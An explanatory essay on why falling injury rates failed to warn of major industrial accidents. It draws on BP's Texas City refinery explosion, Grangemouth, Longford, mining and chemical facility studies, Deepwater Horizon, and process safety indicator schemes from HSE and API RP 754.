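# Personal safety, process safety and which hazard AI lab culture measures should track

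## How BP took falling injury rates for process safety

In July 2004, the chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business visited the company's Texas City refinery, where managers presented a "best ever" recordable injury rate. This rate is the number of work injuries that US rules require employers to record, per 100 full-time workers a year. Eight months later, on March 23, 2005, a cloud of hydrocarbon vapor exploded at the refinery and killed 15 people. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the visit. A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), covered all five of BP's US refineries. The panel is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James A. Baker III.

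### Two sets of figures

The refinery also counted its losses of containment, meaning unplanned escapes of material from pipes and vessels. BP told the Baker Panel that there were 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52 percent in two years. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. Escaped hydrocarbons fuel the fires and explosions in a refinery, so this count bears directly on process safety, unlike a count of falls and sprains.

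The two inquiries provide enough information to compare personal safety at the site, which concerns accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, with the condition of the plant.

| Year | Personal safety, in the judgment of BP's own staff and reviewers | Losses of containment | Process safety action items closed | Equipment inspections overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Excellent (internal study) | 399 | 95% | 2,105 |
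| 2003 | Strong (company audit) | 493 | – | 1,641 |
| 2004 | "Best ever" injury rate (July) | 607 | 79% | 1,788 |

Part of the later rise in the containment series could come from people recording leaks they used to ignore. The series counts reported incidents, and in mid-2003 BP's group safety staff told a board committee that the company would start monitoring losses of containment. The overdue inspections also do not show steady deterioration. The refinery had 8,050 of them in 2000, and the backlog was smaller in 2004 than in 2002.

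Other evidence besides the leaks also suggests that process safety at Texas City was poor. By August 2004, the refinery accounted for $136 million of process safety losses, over 90 percent of the year's total for BP's refining business. Its mechanical availability, the time left for processing after maintenance downtime, ranked 79th among 82 US refineries. The 2002 study that praised personal safety also warned of "a major site incident" because the site had had more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years.

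### Three deaths that the rate left out

BP neglected explosion hazards at Texas City, and it also protected its workers from slips and falls less well than short accounts of the accident suggest.

Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. In May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower during a turnaround, a planned shutdown for maintenance. In September three workers opened a flange on piping they believed they had isolated, and hot water and steam burned all three, two fatally. The recordable injury rate excludes fatalities, so the deaths could not have raised it. In July, about two months after the fatal fall, the managers showed their visitor a "best ever" rate.

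A fall is a personal safety accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board classifies the September burns as a process safety accident because industry guidelines treat opening lines and isolating equipment as part of controlling process hazards, but they could also be called a personal safety accident, since they injured the people standing at the flange. The classification makes little difference here, because Texas City had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion. A site with that record had not got personal safety right, whatever its rate of lesser injuries.

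Some of the improvement in the injury rate may also have come from under-reporting, though it is hard to say how much. The refinery's safety plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, listed among its key risks that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". BP's accident investigators found no direct evidence that anyone deliberately under-reported, but they thought the bonus scheme, which rewarded employees for having fewer incidents, could discourage reporting.

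### What BP reported and what it paid for

Showing an injury rate on a slide does little harm by itself, but BP also reported the rate up the management chain and used it to set pay.

The Baker Panel compared the measures in three reports on health, safety, security and the environment for 2005, covering BP's refining operations, its wider refining and marketing segment, and the company as a whole.

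| Report for 2005 | Deaths, injuries and driving | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | Fatalities; cases with days away from work; recordable injuries; vehicle accidents | Oil spills of one barrel or more; energy intensity; greenhouse gas emissions; sustainable reductions |
| Refining and marketing segment | Workforce fatalities; two counts of third-party fatalities; cases with days away from work; recordable injuries; all vehicle accidents; serious vehicle accidents | Action-item closure; oil spills of one barrel or more; severe spills; completion of health maps |
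| BP Group, for a committee of the board | Fatalities; cases with days away from work; recordable injuries | Uncontrolled releases; greenhouse gas emissions; fines and penalties |

The Panel found only two measures in the segment report with any relevance to process safety, the closure of action items and the number of oil spills. BP had set the threshold for a spill with environmental releases in mind. The board committee's report had a line for uncontrolled releases, which seems more relevant, but the Panel did not identify any process safety indicators in that report. None of the three reports listed overdue inspections, although BP's safety staff had told the board committee in 2003 that the company would monitor them.

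These reports cover the year of the explosion, and BP prepared at least two of them in 2006, so they are only indirect evidence of what executives read beforehand. They are also rather damning evidence of how little the habit changed afterwards. The refining and marketing segment's report to BP's group chief executive on 2004, the year before the explosion, is a plainer example. It claimed "real advancements" in safety performance across the segment and left out Texas City's three major incidents and three deaths.

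BP ran its businesses through performance contracts, which tied managers' pay partly to injury rates and passed each manager's targets down to the managers below. Before 2006, the only safety measure in the contract of the head of refining and marketing was the frequency of injuries that kept people away from work. Contracts for refining's corporate managers included recordable injuries and severe vehicle accidents, and the Texas City plant manager's 2005 contract added oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. Health, safety and environmental measures together typically carried less than 20 percent of the weight in such contracts, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, while financial results and cost reduction carried the most.

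Another bonus scheme, the Variable Pay Plan, covered every worker at the refinery. Cost measures determined 50 percent of the bonus and safety 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004, the safety portion depended entirely on the recordable injury rate. Bonuses could therefore rise even if leaks increased or workers died, and BP's managers did raise the site's bonuses despite the three deaths in 2004.

The refinery's process safety group had its own measures, including relief valve testing, but none of them counted toward anyone's contract or bonus. One measure was the share of process safety action items closed, meaning the repairs and procedure changes required after an audit or accident investigation. Texas City aimed to close 90 percent of these items. It closed 95 percent in 2002 and 79 percent in 2004, and the site's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since BP took the measure out of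 the bonus formula in 2003.

This is one manager's explanation of a drop between two years, and other things were changing at the time. The refinery had eight plant managers in six years, and its budgets were under constant pressure. The explanation is still plausible, since people at Texas City had good reason to notice what the bonus formula contained. The worst figures concerned lessons from past accidents. At the end of 2004, the site had closed 33 percent of the items from process safety incident investigations. The figure was 31 percent in the isomerization unit, which makes gasoline components and was the site of the explosion a few months later.

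In 2005, the Texas City refinery added completion of process safety action items to the bonus scheme. It used this measure alongside "Great Days", which at most BP refineries meant days without a recordable injury, an environmental incident or an effect on the community. The Baker Panel considered the action-item measure an improvement but thought "Great Days" still mostly measured personal safety.

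### The warning from Grangemouth

BP was warned before the Texas City explosion that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions. In May and June 2000, its complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had a large fire in a process unit and two other serious incidents. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated and in 2003 faulted BP for "incorrect assumptions about performance based on lost time accident frequencies" and for having no key indicators for loss of containment.

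In its exchanges with the regulator, BP acknowledged that figures for days away from work could obscure other factors and "provide a false sense of security" when the trend was improving. The Baker Panel similarly found in 2007 that improving injury rates had given BP's executives a "false sense of confidence". Injury rates can mislead in this way because the vast majority of the accidents they count are common and minor.

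In 2004 three senior BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at the Texas City refinery, published an article on Grangemouth. They told other companies that preventing major accidents takes a specific focus on process safety, beyond conventional safety management, and they recommended separate indicators for major hazards. They also reported that cost targets had played a part at Grangemouth, where staff under pressure to save money eventually stopped asking awkward questions.

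BP did respond to all this. In 2001 it issued a group-wide standard on process safety and equipment integrity, partly because of Grangemouth. The Texas City refinery reviewed the standard, decided that its program already covered everything in it, and changed nothing. The proposal to monitor leaks and overdue inspections followed in 2003. BP's executives apparently believed that such measures were enough.

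According to the Panel, they also continued to believe until after the explosion that injury rates indicated acceptable process safety. This is hard to reconcile with what BP had told the British regulator, unless only the engineers and whoever drafted the correspondence had learned the lesson. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board similarly found that a number of managers, including executives, knew or understood little of the lessons from Grangemouth.

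### The Telos assessment

In late 2004, the manager of the Texas City refinery commissioned a safety culture assessment to get what he called the "brutal facts" about the site's management, leadership and behavior. The Telos Group, a safety culture consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, 69 of them supervisors. It delivered its report in January 2005.

The consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents at Texas City". When the site's managers asked what made safety so difficult there, the consultants replied that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve". Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about disaster. Most interviewees thought the company recognized and rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else.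 *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, an account of the investigation in the trade magazine EHS Today, quotes another passage from the summary, in which production staff said that cuts "have gone beyond what is safe in many cases".

The consultants also had an explanation for the seat belts. Injuries to individuals and the budget counted for or against a manager during his or her own time in charge, while the consequences of putting off maintenance might arrive under a later manager. The refinery changed managers about every nine months, so this was a realistic calculation even for someone who understood the difference between personal and process safety.

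Telos finished its assessment two months before the explosion, so hindsight cannot have influenced the answers. The answers also seem to reflect more than anxiety after three deaths in a year, because senior contractors, who could compare Texas City with other plants in the area, pointed to many specific hazards that they said one would not find elsewhere.

However, bad answers to a culture survey do not show which refinery will have an explosion. In the Baker Panel's later survey, 54 percent of operators at BP's Toledo refinery disagreed that management put a high priority on process safety through its actions, compared with 29 percent at Texas City. The comparison is rough because the Panel conducted its survey after the accident, when Texas City was already changing. Still, it suggests that Telos had found a serious problem which at least one other BP refinery may have shared.

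The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. The manager wrote that the evidence was "strong and clear" and that he took responsibility for the results. In February 2005 his team presented the main points, the three deaths and the refinery's poor record of closing action items to two of BP's vice presidents for refining. On March 17, six days before the explosion, he summarized the report for all the plant's supervisors. In the same summary he told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery.

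He also passed on high praise from BP's refining executives for "our Safety Culture response efforts", and thanked the supervisors for safety work that had led the group vice president to raise their bonus scores. BP seems to have given the site credit for acknowledging the problem, though no one had yet fixed it. But in late 2004 the refining leadership had asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005. The manager argued that this was too deep for a plant in that condition, and got less than half of the money restored.

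### Data that changed no decisions

BP already had many of the right numbers, so its problem was not simply a failure to collect them. In August 2004 the site's process safety manager showed the plant's managers how much of BP's process safety losses came from Texas City, and said that process safety was easy to ignore because its accidents, though severe, were infrequent. In September the same manager told the head of the refinery that action-item completion was 63 percent in the second quarter. A presentation to BP's refining leadership that month classed Texas City as high risk. In November the site's leaders gathered all the supervisors and showed them a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work".

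Don Holmstrom, who led the federal investigation, told reporters that audits and studies of the refinery had gone to executives in London and to at least one member of BP's executive board (EHS Today). The Department of Energy (2007), in an advisory that summarized the Baker findings for its own contractors, wrote that BP tracked some relevant measures but "didn't understand or accept" what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. A better indicator corrects only the failure to understand.

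BP's executives had figures on deaths, fire losses and overdue repairs, but the improving injury rate made those figures easier to discount and gave the executives a reason to wait. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining said that the executive leadership had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because personal injury rates had improved. This is one official's account, given after the event, but it is the most direct evidence that the rate changed a decision.

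When managers did act, they tended to treat every accident as a problem of personal behavior. In October 2004, after the fatal burns, the refinery's manager showed senior executives a presentation with photographs of the dead. The manager blamed casual compliance with rules and a tolerance of personal risk, and proposed stricter enforcement. Yet the site's leader had said in a review of the burns that the workers had followed the established procedure for locking out the pump and had broken no work rules. A behavioral program produced 48,000 safety observations at the refinery that year, but it did not typically examine safety systems, management or anything related to process safety.

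Budget pressure may also explain why BP did not act on the warnings, though the company disputes this. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that budget cuts and production pressure had seriously impaired safe operation. A BP spokesman told EHS Today that the budget did not appear to have played a role, since average capital spending at the site had risen from less than $50 million a year in 1996–2000 to $125 million a year in 2001–2004. Holmstrom replied that the increases had gone largely to environmental requirements and to repairs after accidents and outages. BP conceded much of this in its own report, which describes the extra capital as "primarily for investment in clean fuels and other environmental projects". The Baker Panel lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, but believed that the company had not always provided enough.

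The federal investigators have the stronger argument on this narrow point, and it limits how much a better indicator could have helped. If BP had replaced the injury rate with losses of containment in its 2003 bonus formula, managers would have had a reason to care about leaks, but their cost target would still have counted five times as much.

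## Whether injury rates can warn of major accidents

BP's executives held back at Texas City partly because falling injuries there reassured them. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, or CCPS (2014), an American engineering institute, other companies recognized that they had a similar problem.

The argument that injury rates cannot warn of explosions rests on four claims. The first is that minor injuries and major accidents have different causes. The second is that different barriers prevent them, where a barrier is any equipment, procedure or check that stops a hazard from becoming an accident. The third is that major accidents are too rare to show up in the figures. The fourth is that managers focus on what is counted, so a good injury rate can distract them from the plant. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and there is a respectable case that injury rates can warn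 of explosions.

### Different causes and different barriers

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, distinguishes personal safety from process safety by the type of hazard involved. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) points out that most injuries and deaths at work come from personal hazards, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company manages those hazards. He adds that nobody in the airline industry would judge air safety by an airline's lost-time injury rate. That rate counts injuries that keep people off work, such as a baggage handler's strained back, which has no bearing on how well the airline services its engines.

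Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, made the same complaint decades earlier. He recalls in *Safety Newsletter Introduction* that the chemical company ICI appointed him a safety adviser in 1968, after ten years in which its fatal accident rate had worsened. In January 1970 he wrote in *Safety Newsletter Number 16* that everyone criticized the lost-time rate, because it counts a man who slips on the kerb and takes a day off the same as someone seriously injured in an explosion.

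The same newsletter describes three bad leaks of liquids above their boiling points, one of which formed a cloud of flammable vapor about 10 yards across. Two men walked into the cloud to close the valves. None of the leaks caught fire and Kletz mentions no injuries, so the leaks presumably added nothing to the lost-time rate. The newsletter also describes an accident in another division that did count toward the rate, when the leg of an office chair gave way.

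Better evidence on causes comes from mining. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and listed the ten most common causes of incidents at each level of severity. A dash in the table means the cause was not among the ten at that level.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
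| Handling material | – | 34% | – |
| Slip or fall | 10% | 25% | – |
| Machinery | 19% | 11% | – |
| Powered haulage | 29% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Roof fall | 9% | 3% | 73% |
| Dust explosion | 9% | – | 4% |

Handling material caused a third of the injuries that kept people off work, but it was not a main cause of death. Dust explosions appear among the deaths and the near misses but not among the injuries in between, perhaps because an explosion tends either to miss everyone or to kill. Machinery and haulage vehicles, however, caused many deaths and many of the injuries that kept people off work. The claim that deaths and lesser injuries have separate causes is therefore partly true, and how far it holds depends on the hazard.

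The barriers differ more sharply, as an accident at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, shows. On September 25, 1998, according to Kletz's *The Management of Organisational Change* (2003), a pump that supplied warm oil to a heat exchanger stopped, and the exchanger cooled to −48°C. Steel becomes brittle at such temperatures and can fracture if it warms suddenly, so restarting the warm oil could break the exchanger. Neither the operators nor some of their supervisors knew this. The exchanger fractured, and the explosions and fire killed two employees and injured eight.

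A tougher grade of steel could have prevented the fracture, as could an automatic trip to shut off the cold liquid. Esso had intended to carry out a hazard and operability study, a systematic search for ways a process can go wrong, but repeatedly postponed it and then forgot it. The company had also moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne, so operators could no longer ask them questions informally. These barriers have little to do with the measures that prevent personal injuries, such as safety boots and precautions against falls from ladders. Longford had an impeccable lost-time injury rate, according to Hopkins. Kletz thought the wider company had taken its own very low injury rate as evidence that safety was under control.

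### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones is usually traced to Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention. In 1931, after working with around 1,500 organizations, he concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. This ratio is usually drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top, as in the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*.

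*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) separates two ideas that later writers built on this drawing. The first is that lesser and more severe incidents occur in a triangular ratio, and the second is that both have similar causes. Many safety managers then inferred that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. The safety consultant Fred Manuele calls this a myth.

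Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers. Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) reports that he looked for the research behind them and couldn't find it. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he and his co-author had relied entirely on the earlier editions. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele also noticed that Heinrich revised the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

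Other pyramids have different ratios. After the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, Knox (1990), in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*, asked what should replace the lost-time rate and turned to a version with 10 non-disabling injuries and 30 cases of property damage for each lost-time injury. This doesn't contradict Heinrich, because the categories differ, but it shows how much the ratio depends on what people choose to count. Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of measure mattered, since they got a neat triangle when they ranked mines by total days lost but no strict one when they sorted incidents by degree of injury.

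Even if the ratio described the past exactly, reducing minor injuries would not necessarily reduce major accidents. A plant might have 60 minor injuries a year, 56 from slips and lifting and 4 from escapes of process fluid, where only the escapes can lead to an explosion. A campaign on footwear and lifting halves the 56 to 28, but maintenance gets worse and the injuries from escapes double to 8. The plant now has 36 minor injuries, a fall of 40 percent. If the chance of an explosion is proportional to the number of injuries from escapes, it has doubled.

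Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale for the view that the confusion between personal and process safety began when many commentators misread the triangle to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. A sprained ankle is not a precursor of a fatal leak, though a leak that injures nobody may well be.

*Accidents just happen*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, goes further and argues that US labor statistics directly refute the triangle's predictions, because minor injuries fell over a decade while serious and fatal ones stayed level or rose. This is too strong. National totals mix industries whose shares of the workforce change, and companies can more easily leave a minor injury unrecorded than a death. Still, the figures are a problem for anyone who expects serious and fatal injuries to fall along with minor ones.

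### Ten quiet years

Counting major accidents instead of injuries would not usually distinguish a well-run plant from a badly run one, because both are likely to have none.

One plant might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and another a 1 in 100 chance. A plant with a yearly chance *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of going *n* years without a major accident. Over ten years, that is 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990 for the safer plant and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 for the more dangerous one. Ten years without a major accident are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely at the safer plant, although its yearly risk is ten times lower. Someone who started with even odds on which plant they were looking at should, after ten such years, be about 52 percent confident that it is the safer one.

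It would take roughly 254 years without an accident for the evidence to favor the safer plant by a factor of ten. An accident would be much more informative, since the chance of at least one in ten years is about 0.010 at the safer plant and 0.096 at the other, but that evidence would come only after the plant had exploded.

A large company can learn more from a decade without an accident. If it owns 25 plants of the same type, it accumulates 250 plant-years in that time, and an accident-free record is nearly ten times as likely for the safer type of plant as for the more dangerous one. Hopkins calls this a "zoom effect". A regulator can sensibly watch the death rate of a whole industry, but a single site may go many years without a death and needs to track something more frequent.

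This helps explain the appeal of injury rates, which supply plenty of events to count. It also explains a disagreement between Hopkins and the Baker Panel. The Panel blamed BP partly for relying on lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened. Hopkins replied that the problem with an injury count is that it measures the wrong hazard. A lagging indicator works well if the events it counts are relevant and frequent enough to give a rate. He gave the example of Chinese coal mines, where, by his figure, well over 10,000 miners died each year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the death rate did not change, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

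Hopkins has the stronger argument. The Panel itself recommended that BP count fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, all of which can be counted only after they happen. In 2005, BP's own investigation, led by its executive John Mogford, had similarly recommended leading indicators, or at least lagging indicators of "relevant, more frequent incidents".

Injury rates could still help predict major accidents, even though major accidents are rare, if the two share a cause. But a single plant has too few major accidents to find out from its own history whether injury rates predict them.

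### What managers attend to

The claim about attention is different because it implies that tracking an injury rate could do harm. Hopkins has argued that companies focus on what they measure and give less attention to what they do not, and that focusing on lost-time injuries can make them complacent about major hazards.

The Texas City refinery's recordable injury rate before the explosion was one third of the industry average, according to figures Hopkins takes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, even though safety made up only a tenth of the workers' bonus formula. Hopkins's explanation is that a bonus also works as praise, so it can influence managers by more than its cash value. Another possible explanation is that people reported fewer of their injuries. Either would make the injury rate a worse guide to the state of the plant.

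Even without a bonus, other financial incentives may have the same effect. Fewer injuries soon reduce what a company pays in workers' compensation, whereas it receives no payment for avoiding an explosion.

But measuring a hazard does not ensure that a company attends to it. BP counted its leaks at Texas City, and Hopkins observes that this measure did not matter to the company. Longford and Texas City are also a biased sample, since people chose them because they blew up, and many plants with good injury rates did not. To find out whether injury rates can warn of major accidents, one has to compare sites that had such accidents with sites that did not.

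### The case for a common culture

We have good reason to expect such a comparison to find a link, because the same managers set the budget for handrails and for relief valves. Although Manuele criticizes Heinrich, he thinks that most accidents originate in decisions made above the level of the worker. He describes a death from toxic gas at a site where management declined to replace a failing detection system and cut the maintenance staff by a third, while supervisors let people enter without testing the air. Managers like these might well neglect everyday hazards, such as unsafe stairs, too.

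Calamities often occur at places with a bad reputation for injuries, according to Chemical Processing's *Safety Statistics Can Get You into a Scrape* (2009), which mentions an August 2008 fire at Bayer's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Such cases are open to the same objection as Longford.

*Linking OII and RMP Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) directly tested whether injury rates can warn of major accidents. US law requires facilities that store more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to report their accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency. The study matched these reports with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, for 1,086 facilities in 1996–2000. The table compares mean annual rates of injury and illness per 100 full-time workers at facilities that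 did and did not report an accident.

| Type of chemical accident | Rate at facilities with one | Rate at facilities without |
|---|---|---|
| Injured someone | 3.36 (95 facilities) | 3.42 (985 facilities) |
| Caused death, major property damage, evacuation, sheltering or environmental damage | 2.62 (53 facilities) | 3.46 (1,027 facilities) |

In these raw figures, the facilities with chemical accidents had slightly lower injury rates than those without. This is mostly because they were in different industries. Poultry processors have high injury rates but hold relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants tend to have lower injury rates and hold more dangerous chemicals.

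The researchers therefore adjusted for hazard. For each chemical on a site, they divided the largest quantity on hand by its reporting threshold and took the base-2 logarithm. A site's hazard score was the sum of these logarithms, so doubling the stock of one chemical adds one point. More hazardous facilities did tend to have fewer injuries (the rank correlation between hazard score and injury rate was −0.44).

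After this adjustment, injury rates had no statistically significant association with either type of accident. There was weak evidence that facilities with very high rates, above 10 injuries per 100 workers, were more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone (p = 0.14). When the two industries were analyzed separately, a similar pattern was weak among food processors (p = 0.13) and almost absent among chemical manufacturers (p = 0.46).

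With 95 facilities in one group and 53 in the other, the study could easily have produced a null result even if there were a moderate link. Most of these accidents were also far smaller than the one at Texas City, and only about three of the matched facilities reported a fatal one. But a chemical accident that hurts employees also adds to the facility's injury count, which should have nudged the data toward a positive association. Elliott and colleagues concluded that a low injury rate gives no assurance of a low risk of chemical accidents, and that there is marginal support for treating a high rate as a warning.

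They also mention an earlier study in which scores on a safety survey at 12 facilities of one company closely tracked injury rates over three years. So a safety survey can be a valid measure of something, but this result doesn't show whether the survey would have tracked explosions as well.

The mining data are more favorable to the idea of a common culture. Moore and colleagues asked whether a mine's less serious incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the probability of a fatal accident, before and after they adjusted for hours worked at the mine.

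| Each additional incident | Before adjusting for hours | After adjusting for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Big mines have more of every kind of incident, which explains much of the difference between the columns. The study treats the two sets of figures as upper and lower bounds because adjusting for hours might also hide some real effects. Even after the adjustment, mines that lost more than 100 working days in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a death the next year as mines that lost none.

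So severe injuries predicted deaths, and the common injuries that make up most of a recordable rate added little or nothing to the prediction once the researchers adjusted for hours. Almost three quarters of the near misses were roof falls, which are failures of a barrier against a deadly hazard and are more like leaks at a refinery than sprains.

The study is about mines where someone died, and 87 percent of the deaths were in accidents that killed one person. To stop a single catastrophe from distorting the results, the researchers recorded only whether a mine had a death in a given year. The Upper Big Branch disaster of 2010, which killed 29 miners, therefore counts the same as a single death. This method is sensible, but it makes the results mostly evidence about severe personal safety accidents. The study gives little reason to think that a company could predict a disaster like Upper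 Big Branch from its injury rate.

### Choosing which plants to inspect

Regulators, like managers, can mistakenly rely on injury rates to judge the risk of a major accident. US workplace inspectors used these rates to choose which sites to inspect, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticized the practice after the Texas City refinery explosion.

Texas City's injury rate was a third of the industry average, so the refinery would have been far down a list of facilities ranked by injury rate. Elliott and colleagues' data suggest that this was not an isolated case, since the facilities with the highest injury rates tended to be the ones with the least hazardous chemicals. Many poultry plants would rank above refineries on such a list.

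Ranking workplaces by injury rate is a reasonable way to protect poultry workers, who have more injuries to prevent, but it does little for people who work or live near a large stock of flammable liquid. A regulator concerned with both hazards needs a separate list of workplaces for each.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Oil and gas leaked from the well for nearly three months. The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time accident, and managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day partly to mark that record.

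BP's own investigators, whom Manuele quotes, attributed the accident to a "complex and interlinked series of mechanical failures", together with human judgments, engineering design and poor coordination between teams, rather than to any single action. None of these problems would have shown up in an injury rate beforehand. The case is good evidence that a blowout can follow a long run without lost-time injuries.

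The evidence that the injury record also misled people is inconclusive. ISHN's *Performance indicators are key safety components* links the disaster to BP's emphasis on personal safety, but largely by repeating what the Baker Panel had said about BP's refineries. The beliefs of refinery executives in 2005 are weak evidence of how people judged the risks of a well in 2010. The celebration on the rig is more suggestive, though people can be proud of an injury record without thinking it makes a blowout unlikely.

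By 2006, at least one senior person at BP, Mogford, understood the problem. He told a process safety conference that year not to "get seduced by personal accident measures", which have their place but do not warn of accidents like Texas City (ISHN). Four years later, BP had a worse disaster in its drilling business. Either the lesson from refining had not reached the people in drilling, or knowing it was not enough to prevent the disaster.

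### What an injury rate is still good for

Injury rates are least useful as reassurance, which is how companies most want to use them. A low rate is poor evidence that a plant will not explode, and even poorer evidence if managers' pay depends on the rate. Even if the same careless culture caused both sprains and leaks, a company that rewarded people for reducing sprains would give them a reason to work on sprains alone. The injury rate could then fall without the culture improving.

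A high injury rate deserves more attention than a low one. The evidence linking very high rates to chemical accidents is limited, but investigating them takes little effort, and the injuries are worth preventing anyway. Deaths and disabling injuries deserve much more attention. At Texas City, the three deaths in 2004 were a better warning than the injury rate, which excluded them and was called the "best ever".

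In a 1970 newsletter, Kletz passed on a suggestion from Britain's Chief Inspector of Factories that would have made injury figures more useful for warning of major accidents. Companies would sort their lost-time accidents into those that might have killed someone, those that might have caused serious injury, and the rest. Slips on the kerb would go in the last group, and companies would give most of their attention to the other two. Kletz asked whether any safety officer would like to present the year's results this way and include dangerous occurrences, so that a vapor cloud that hurt nobody would count for more than an accident with a broken chair.

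## What refineries measure instead of injuries

Kletz wanted companies to sort their injuries by how much worse each accident could have been. After Grangemouth and Texas City, regulators and oil companies went further and began counting plant failures, whether or not anyone got hurt. The Baker Panel also tried to measure safety culture, meaning the shared values, beliefs and habits that determine how an organization treats its hazards.

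### Two kinds of indicator for each set of barriers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had faulted BP's indicators at Grangemouth, later published a guide to choosing better ones, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). The guide recommends "dual assurance", which means tracking each important set of barriers with both a lagging and a leading indicator. The lagging indicator counts the times the barriers failed. The leading indicator is a routine check that people are doing the work that keeps the barriers in order.

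HSE works through the example of a site that unloads chemicals from ships and stores them in 160 tanks. The company first lists the major accidents it could have, such as a leak from a pipeline or a fire in a tank, and then their immediate causes, such as wear, corrosion and overfilling. Next it identifies the systems that guard against each cause. This site has ten, including staff competence, alarms and permits for dangerous work. For the inspection and maintenance system, HSE chooses three indicators.

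| Type | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Lagging | Number of unexpected leaks due to the failure of a hose, coupling, pump, valve, flange, pipe, tank or instrument |
| Leading | Share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification at inspection or testing |
| Leading | Share of required maintenance actions that staff complete on time |

HSE considered counting fires caused by faulty electrical equipment but dropped the measure because such fires should be very rare, and a count that is nearly always zero is of little use to a single site. It also dropped the share of scheduled inspections that staff complete. Many companies use this measure, but how well the equipment performs is much closer to the outcome they want.

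Texas City's backlog of overdue inspections was one of these weaker indicators. If the refinery had cleared the backlog, its managers would have known that someone had inspected the equipment, but not whether it worked.

Dual assurance also makes it easier to monitor a dangerous plant, which can go ten years without a major accident. Under HSE's definition, a lagging indicator can record the failure of an important control even if nobody is hurt, nothing is damaged and nothing leaks. Such failures should happen often enough to track at one site, and unlike sprains, they involve the barriers against explosions.

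HSE's advice for when the two indicators conflict is only partly convincing. If the leading indicators are on target but the leaks continue, HSE concludes that the control system is probably ineffective. This part seems right, since staff can finish all their maintenance on time and still be maintaining the wrong things.

If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging indicator is satisfactory, HSE concludes that the company has probably chosen leading indicators too far removed from the control that matters. For instance, it might track induction training when the site's safety depends on competence at one particular task. But a plant can also neglect maintenance for years before it leaks, and HSE observes that chance often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic. A manager who followed HSE's advice too readily could dismiss an early warning because nothing had gone wrong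 yet.

### The four tiers of Recommended Practice 754

HSE's indicators depend on the hazards and barriers of each site, so they are of little use for comparing companies. Whewell (2012), speaking for an offshore regulator at a federal hearing, argued that indicators for major accidents must follow each company's own processes, risks and controls. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that industry and labor agree on comparable indicators for nationwide public reporting and on others for use at individual sites.

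The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, published *Recommended Practice 754* in 2010, building on definitions that CCPS had drawn up in 2007. The current edition, the third, dates from 2021 and sorts indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What a site counts | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process safety events with the most serious consequences | Nationwide public reporting |
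| 2 | Process safety events with lesser consequences | Nationwide public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Internal |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of the management system | Internal |

In a presentation of the standard for API, Keim defines a process safety event as an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material from a process. The release must harm people, affect the community, damage equipment or exceed a threshold quantity, which depends on how much harm the material could do.

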